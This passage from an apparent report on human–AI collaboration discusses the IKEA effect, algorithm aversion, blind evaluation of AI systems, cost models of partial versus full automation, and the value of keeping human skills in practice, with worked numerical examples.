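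People also tend to rate their AI-assisted work lower than work they make alone. In three studies, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 651 regular users of AI to recall one creative work they had made with AI and one they had made without it. In the study with the fullest results, people rated the quality of their AI-assisted work at 4.9 out of 7 and that of their unaided work at 5.4. They also thought the AI-assisted work was less creative, would sell for less, and contained less of their love. After the researchers adjusted for how much effort each work had taken, the difference in quality ratings disappeared, and people thought the AI-assisted work would sell for slightly more.

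This is what the IKEA effect would predict if people judge their work partly by the effort they remember putting into it. But people chose which works to make with AI, and they may have chosen to make their favourite projects without it. More than twice as many of the unaided works in that study as of the AI-assisted ones were crafts or other do-it-yourself projects. The makers also rated quality and price themselves, with no bids or outside judges, so they may have marked down anything they associated with AI.

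Outsiders judge a person's contribution separately from the quality of the result. According to *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026), using a personalised AI can raise the credit people receive for an image without raising its aesthetic value. An artist who has spent days adapting an AI model to their style may get more credit for the picture, even though viewers find it no more beautiful.

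If these findings carry over to offices, employees who rate their own results will tend to rate unaided work above joint work, and joint work above anything the AI did alone, regardless of actual quality. Nobody has tested this ranking directly. Even a modest bias would matter. Quality ratings in Carson and colleagues' study had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so an effect of 0.38 standard deviations would be about half a point, more than the 0.43-point difference in Hosanagar and Ahn's experiment between stories students wrote with an AI and stories they only approved.

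### Accepting an algorithm that people can adjust

An organisation can choose the better system and still fail to get people to use it. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. People lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake, which is the classic form of algorithm aversion.

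The same three researchers reported a partial remedy in 2018. People predicted how students had done in a maths test and earned more for accuracy. They could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Reducing the limit to two points made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much.

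This finding differs from the IKEA effect, though the two often appear together. People chose the adjustable model before they had adjusted anything, so they can't have been valuing their own work. Their responses after using it are closer to the IKEA effect. People who had used an adjustable model were more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model again. The experiments don't show whether this was because they had contributed something or because they had seen the model do well.

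Letting people adjust a model's forecasts can encourage them to use it with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the model's forecasts are off by 18 points on average and people's own forecasts by 24. If a third of people use the model, the average error is 22 points. If people can adjust its forecasts by up to two points, and three-quarters then use it, the average error falls to 21, even if every adjustment makes the forecast worse by the full two points. With a limit of ten points and the same share of users, adjustments that made every forecast worse by the full ten would raise the average error to 27. The limit should be small, because a larger one attracts few extra users and allows much more damage. If an organisation can use the model for everyone, the error is 18, so adjustments are worth allowing only if people could otherwise refuse to use the model or have information it lacks.

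Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 and again found that people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could change its results slightly. Letting people influence how the algorithm was set up reduced their aversion much less. A firm should therefore not expect inviting staff to help configure an AI tool to increase its use as much as letting them edit the output. This does not contradict the IKEA effect, which concerns how people value a system after they have worked on it.

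Aversion to AI isn't universal either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025), people estimated how much of a fake news article AI had written. They would pay more for help from an AI detector than from other participants, although the detector was no more useful. For articles by the stronger of two language models, the human helpers were better. A firm that assumes its staff will resist AI might therefore encourage them to rely on a tool they already trust too much.

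### Three cases in which the maker decides

The value people feel in their own work may be a real benefit to them, or it may be an error that leads them to choose something worse. This depends partly on what they believe. Someone who bids 23 cents for a paper crane because they like having made it is not making a mistake, but someone who expects strangers to pay 21 cents for it probably is. It also depends on who is harmed if the work is worse than its maker thinks.

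Suppose a hobbyist spends an evening making a picture with an AI to hang in the hall, and prefers it to the better one the AI could have made from a single sentence. This preference doesn't need correcting, because the hobbyist gets the pleasure and also lives with any defects. A more capable AI could even leave them worse off if it removed the steps they enjoyed. The situation changes only if they try to sell the picture, because they then have to predict its value to people who had no part in making it.

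A manager's home-built AI system is different because other people have to use it. Suppose a manager spends three months writing instructions for a customer support assistant and connecting it to the firm's documents. The assistant correctly answers 70% of the 10,000 questions customers send each month, while a system the firm could buy at the same cost answers 78%. If the manager keeps the home-built system out of pride, the manager gets real satisfaction from it, but 800 more customer questions a month get a wrong answer or none.

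None of the studies above shows that managers behave this way. The claim about their choice of system is an inference from experiments showing that people overvalue small things they have just made, and that making something with ChatGPT can raise what they would pay for ChatGPT. Three months of work might create a stronger attachment than ten minutes with a storage box, or daily complaints from customers might destroy it. Pelled describes some evidence against the inference, a 2017 study by Fink and Geldman in which 80 people took part in creating a mobile app. Builders would pay no more for it than non-builders, and people who had to design the program themselves would pay less.

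The manager may also have good reasons to keep the system. Staff who built it may be able to repair it faster, or the firm may not want to send its documents to a supplier. These advantages belong in the comparison, preferably with numbers. If repairs take two hours instead of two days and the system fails once a year, the time saved is unlikely to make up for 800 bad answers a month. Attachment is a more plausible explanation if the manager can't say what evidence would justify replacing the system.

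Doctors who override a more accurate algorithm may do so because they worked to reach their own diagnosis and so value it more. This is an inference, because the experiments on the IKEA effect tested products and texts, not medical judgements. Overconfidence in their own information, or aversion to an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, can also explain the behaviour without the IKEA effect. Whatever the cause, a bad override harms the patient, so the doctor's satisfaction in having reached the diagnosis can't justify it.

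An override is right if the doctor knows something the algorithm doesn't, and a hospital can check how often this happens. Suppose the algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The doctor overrides it in 100 cases and is right in 30. The overrides correct 30 mistakes and introduce 70, so 860 of the final decisions are right. If all errors are equally bad, overriding helps only when the doctor is right in more than half of the overrides.

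If missing a cancer is instead as bad as 20 needless recalls, overriding the algorithm to recall a patient is worthwhile whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, and overriding it to clear a patient is worthwhile only when the chance is below that. A hospital could therefore let doctors add recalls freely but ask for a second opinion before they cancel one.

Small adjustments are harder to apply here than in forecasting, because recalling a patient is a yes-or-no decision. The hospital could instead let the doctor move the algorithm's estimate of the chance of cancer by up to half a percentage point. With a recall threshold of 3%, the doctor could then change the decision only for scans that the algorithm puts between 2.5% and 3.5%. Doctors might accept the algorithm more readily with this control, but none of the studies above tested it on clinical decisions. The limit would also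 prevent a doctor from acting on a serious problem that the algorithm had missed, unless the hospital kept a separate way to report one.

### Rating without knowing who made it

An organisation can hide which AI system produced an answer from the people judging it, just as the outsiders who bid on the origami did not know who had folded it. To compare the home-built support assistant with the one on sale, the firm could give both the same 200 customer questions. It would remove names and distinctive formatting, put each pair of answers in random order, and ask people who had worked on neither system to choose the better one. The firm should decide beforehand what result would make it switch. Otherwise the manager could decide after seeing the results that the home-built system's strengths were the ones that mattered.

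With 200 pairs, the firm has about an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 60 to 40. Detecting a preference of 55 to 45 with the same probability would take about 780 pairs. If the smaller test shows no clear preference, the firm can reasonably choose the cheaper system or let the manager keep the one they like.

The builders can also take part, which would show how much their attachment affects their judgement. Suppose they give their own system 8 out of 10 and its rival 6 when the answers are labelled with the system's name, but give them 6.5 and 7 on a different set of answers without names. Their system has gone from two points ahead to half a point behind, so knowing which one was theirs had added 2.5 points to its lead. The builders should rate the unlabelled answers first, because reading labelled ones might teach them to recognise their own system's style. The firm can also ask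 them to guess which unlabelled answers came from their system. If they are right far more than half the time, the rating wasn't blind.

The same method works for comparing joint work with a division of tasks. A communications department could have its staff write some press releases together with an AI and have the AI draft others from a staff member's outline, then give them all to editors who don't know which is which. It could separately ask the writers how much they enjoyed each method. If the editors see no difference, the writers' enjoyment is a good reason to choose one method over the other.

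Blind raters can still be wrong, like the graders in the BCG experiment who gave high marks to well-written mistakes. A customer's question about a refund has a correct answer, so someone should check that the reply is correct before anyone rates its style. For a diagnosis, the hospital needs the biopsy result to check whether the doctor was right. A rating is useful only for what no later result can settle, such as how clearly the doctor explained the diagnosis to the patient.

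## How much to automate once cost, failure and skill are counted

A firm can use a blind comparison to find out which arrangement gives the best results, but not whether the improvement is worthwhile. That depends partly on what the firm spends on the AI and the staff who work with it. It also depends on the damage when the AI fails and the practice people need to be able to take over, which budgets for new software seldom include.

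### Why a firm might stop short of full automation

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI to pay for, not just whether to automate. A more accurate AI leaves less work for the staff but costs more. The firm's total cost is

*W(1 − ar) + K*

where *W* is the cost of having people do the whole task, *a* is the share of the task that AI could do at all, *r* is the share of that part the AI takes over, and *K* is the cost of the AI.

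*K* rises steeply because of *scaling laws*, the regular patterns by which AI models improve with size, data and training. The usual measure is *loss*, how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the right answers. Li and colleagues retrained an image-recognition model for tasks with 2 to 500 possible answers and fitted a curve to the results. On the simplest tasks, halving the part of the loss that depends on the length of training takes about 5.7 times as much training, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 32 times as much.

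To estimate *r*, the researchers use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that one can think of as the number of yes-or-no questions left to answer. If a scan could show any of eight equally likely conditions, finding the right one takes three questions. If the AI narrows the list to two, one question remains, and the model counts two-thirds of the doctor's work as saved. In general,

*r = (H₀ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₂)*

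where *H₀* is the uncertainty at the start, *H₁* is what the AI leaves, and *H₂* is what an ordinary worker's error rate would leave. When the AI leaves no more uncertainty than a worker would, *r* is 1 and the firm can automate that part fully.

Li and colleagues support this measure with experiments in which people took longer to respond when they faced more uncertainty. But many of those experiments timed simple choices. A doctor who has to choose between the last two conditions may need to study the whole scan again, in which case the AI has saved much less than two-thirds of the work.

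An invented example shows how the model produces three outcomes. A small firm spends $10,000 a year on a task, and a large one spends $100,000. AI could do the whole task, and an AI system would cost both firms the same.

| Share of work the AI does | Cost of the AI | Total, small firm | Total, large firm | Total for each of ten large firms sharing one AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
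| 60% | $15,000 | $19,000 | $55,000 | $41,500 |
| 90% | $30,000 | $31,000 | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 100% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 |

The small firm should automate nothing. The large firm should stop at 90%, because automating the last 10% of the work would cost $30,000 in AI and save only $10,000 in wages. Ten large firms that share a system should automate everything, because the same $30,000 would save them $100,000 between them.

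### The 11% estimate

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in the US economy, such as inspecting luggage. People who knew the jobs estimated how often workers make mistakes, and GPT-4o estimated how many visual decisions each task requires. If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for tasks computer vision could do, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing because they are too small to recover the cost.

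If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared one system for each task, the proportion of visual work worth automating would rise to 96.7%. If the whole economy did, it would reach 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points of full automation. Even then, the automated work would account for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build their own systems but count against it for shared systems, and firms now commonly buy AI from suppliers that serve thousands of customers. There seems to be little reason to expect the long run to resemble the case in which no firms share systems, even though Li and colleagues regard economy-wide sharing as an upper limit and firms do differ in how they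 carry out what looks like the same task.

Partial automation can also leave people very little work. Where sharing within an industry led to partial automation, the AI took over 93.4% of the visual work on average. But how much was worth automating depended heavily on the complexity of the work. Airport screeners sort what they see into a few categories, and nearly all their visual work was worth automating fully. Zoologists may have to distinguish more than 250 species, and less than half of their visual work was worth automating, none of it fully.

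These estimates come from small vision models and a survey in late 2023, so they are a poor guide to what a firm should automate with the AI of late 2026. The model behind them also leaves out any benefit from accuracy above the human level, though a screening clinic would pay for an AI that missed fewer cancers than its doctors, even if it saved no time.

The model also assumes that people finish the remaining work to the usual standard. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, drop that assumption. In their model, a worker divides limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. A better AI always raises total output if the worker judges the AI correctly. But it can lower output if the worker overrates it, because the worker then cuts effort on each project by more than the extra projects can make up for.

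Suppose an AI gets 80% of cases right and a reviewer catches half of its errors, so 90% of the final results are right. The firm then pays for an upgraded version that gets 85% right. The reviewer thinks the new version hardly ever fails and catches only a fifth of its errors, so the share of final results that are right falls to 88%.

### Whether the last step stays expensive

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seem to contradict the idea of diminishing returns. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of the company's models after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Li and colleagues use the same kind of measure, but OpenAI's figures are for predicting its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, calculates that loss fell by about 0.022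 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't refute diminishing returns, because the analysis plots loss against release date, not cost. Loss could fall faster because OpenAI spent more or found better methods, even if each extra dollar still reduced it by less than the one before. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, in which case the fast pace might not last. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that the test data were limited.

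Pretraining loss is also an incomplete guide to what AI can do at work. It leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The trend in loss also broke recently, but two capability indexes show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

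However, diminishing returns alone don't justify partial automation. The last step must also stay expensive compared with wages. In the invented example, suppose that every AI price falls by two-thirds. The large firm then pays $20,000 in total whether it automates 90% of the work or all of it, and any further fall makes full automation cheaper. The last tenth still costs as much to automate as the first nine-tenths, but that cost now equals the wages it would save.

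Li and colleagues may well have measured the shape of the cost curve correctly for a given moment, but their estimate of how much to automate goes out of date as prices change. A firm that stopped at 90% automation last year should redo the calculation with this year's prices.

### Sudden changes of arrangement

Steady progress in AI can abruptly change how a firm works. In a two-step example from *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an AI that succeeds at the easy step with probability *q* succeeds at the hard one with probability *q*¹¹. When *q* is below 0.5, the firm does best without AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it should use AI for the easy step only. Above that, it should let the AI do both steps in a row.

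At the second switch, the AI still succeeds at the hard step only about 40% of the time. When its success rate on the easy step reaches 99%, its success rate on the hard step is about 90%.

While a firm keeps the same arrangement, each improvement in the AI saves less than the one before. The savings from improvement jump when the firm switches to the next arrangement, so a manager who gained little from the last two upgrades could be wrong to expect little from the next.

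A firm that switches slightly too late loses hardly any money, because the two arrangements cost the same at the switching point. But the switch makes a large difference to the staff, since people who did the hard step every day may stop doing it altogether.

Individual workers face similar jumps. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, to delegate it to AI and check the result, or to delegate it without checking. Which is best depends partly on how reliably the worker can check. A worker whose checking gets slightly worse may stop checking entirely because it is no longer worth the effort.

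Competition can force a firm to automate even if it would rather keep its people. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence*, employment changes gradually when AI displaces workers inside firms that use both people and AI, but it can change suddenly when AI firms outcompete human ones.

Returning work to people is harder than automating it. Qi and Wang recount that the payments company Klarna publicised its chatbot's ability to handle the work of hundreds of customer service agents, then later moved to bring human workers back. A firm can hire and train support agents within months, but a hospital that had stopped employing radiologists would wait years for new ones.

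*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) includes this cost of rebuilding in a model of a whole economy, where firms can automate or keep people working with AI. If most firms have already automated, even a planner seeking the best result for everyone might leave them automated, and this happens more often when rebuilding costs more. Deciding that human teams are not worth rebuilding is therefore not evidence that firms were right to let them go.

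### Skill as an asset that needs upkeep

A firm can maintain its employees' ability to work without AI as it would a backup generator, in case it is needed. This means having people do some cases by hand that the AI could have done more cheaply.

Suppose people have to take over *F* cases a year because the AI can't handle them. Without practice, their success rate on these cases falls by *D*, which causes *F × D* extra failures. If each failure costs *L*, practice that prevents the fall is worth paying for when its yearly cost, *C*, satisfies

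*C < F × D × L*

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 cases a year and saves $20 on each one it automates. Having people do 500 by hand for practice costs it $10,000 in lost savings. Suppose also that without this practice, their success rate on cases they take over would fall by 15 percentage points, and that each failure costs $10,000. If people take over 100 cases a year, the practice prevents 15 failures on average and saves $150,000. If they take over only one, it saves $1,500 on average, which is less than it costs. The practice pays for itself from about seven takeovers a year.

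The firm could also choose a number of practice cases between 0 and 500. Suppose 100 cases would limit the fall to 7 points, and 250 would limit it to 3. The table shows the cost of practice plus the expected cost of failures caused by lost skill.

| Cases done by hand | Fall in success | Total with 1 takeover | Total with 10 | Total with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | $1,500 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
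| 100 | 7 points | $2,700 | $9,000 | $72,000 |
| 250 | 3 points | $5,300 | $8,000 | $35,000 |
| 500 | None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With ten takeovers, 500 practice cases would satisfy the formula, but the total cost would be even lower with 250. The firm should add practice only until the next batch would cost more than it saves.

*D* is the figure a firm is least likely to know. Studies of doctors who used AI for colonoscopies found anything from no detectable drop to a drop of six points. With 100 takeovers, this uncertainty hardly matters, because 500 practice cases are worthwhile if they prevent a drop of just one point, but with seven takeovers the decision depends entirely on *D*. *D* may also depend on *F*, since people who often take over get practice from doing so.

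Rare failures can justify as much practice as frequent ones if they do enough damage. One takeover every ten years with $10 million at stake has the same expected cost as 100 takeovers a year with $10,000 at stake in each. Bainbridge remarked that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, which fits this calculation only where a failure does great damage.

Practice costs more than $20 per case if people are less accurate than the AI. If their success rate on the 500 practice cases is five percentage points lower, they cause 25 extra failures, which at $10,000 each cost $250,000, far more than the practice saves. Even with 100 takeovers a year, practice on real cases saves money in this example only if people's success rate is less than about three points below the AI's. A firm can avoid most of this cost by having the AI check the work before it goes out,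 or by having people practice on old cases with known answers.

Practice may also make people better at noticing the AI's errors, a benefit the formula leaves out. If the AI makes 200 errors a year, each missed error costs $500, and practice helps reviewers catch 20 more of them, the firm saves another $10,000 a year. The firm should count this benefit only if someone reviews the AI's work.

### Why firms may train too few people

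A firm that keeps its current experts in practice gets most of the benefit, because the experts can use their skill the same year. Training a beginner is riskier because the benefit comes later, and the person may have left by then. Suppose training costs a firm $60,000 and makes a junior worth an extra $100,000 over the following years. If half of the juniors leave right after training, the firm gets back an average of only $50,000 for each one it trains. It will stop training them, even though the training adds $40,000 more to the economy than it costs.

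Juniors have traditionally covered part of this cost by doing routine work while they learn. A junior who earns $50,000 and does $45,000 worth of routine work costs the firm only $5,000 to train. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's routine work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and the cost of training rises to $45,000. The junior is as able as before and may need the routine work just as much to learn.

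*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) models this problem in an economy where workers gain skill from the tasks they do and some later become managers. In the model, the amount of automation, what people learn and how they move into management all depend on one another. A firm that only compares the price of AI with a junior's wage overlooks the value the junior may later have as a manager.

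AI can also make beginners more productive, as it did for the customer support agents, so firms have a reason to hire them. Junior hiring therefore doesn't have to fall. Which effect is stronger will differ between occupations.

A study of new hires and a study of total employment can also appear to contradict each other when both are right. Suppose a firm employs 100 juniors, of whom 20 leave or are promoted each year, and it cuts its yearly intake from 20 to 10. Hiring has halved, but after a year the number of juniors has fallen by only 10%. Neither study would show that AI was the cause unless it compared these jobs with similar ones that AI affects less, because firms also hire fewer beginners when business is slow.

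Steady hiring wouldn't prove that juniors are still learning either, because a firm could hire as many as ever and let AI do the work that would have taught them.

Some of this training might be wasted. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do the expert's job before the junior is ready for it, the expected benefit in the example above falls from $100,000 to $50,000, and training isn't worth its cost even to the economy as a whole. This argument against training gets stronger the faster AI improves. It is weakest for work that people would have to take over during a failure because the work couldn't wait for a fix.

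Firms could split the cost of keeping people ready to take over from AI. A firm with one takeover a year can't justify spending $10,000 on practice to save $1,500, but seven such firms could share one practised team and save $10,500 between them. This works only if they need the team at different times. Buying the same AI service is what made full automation cheap, but if all seven firms do so, an outage would mean they all need the team at once.
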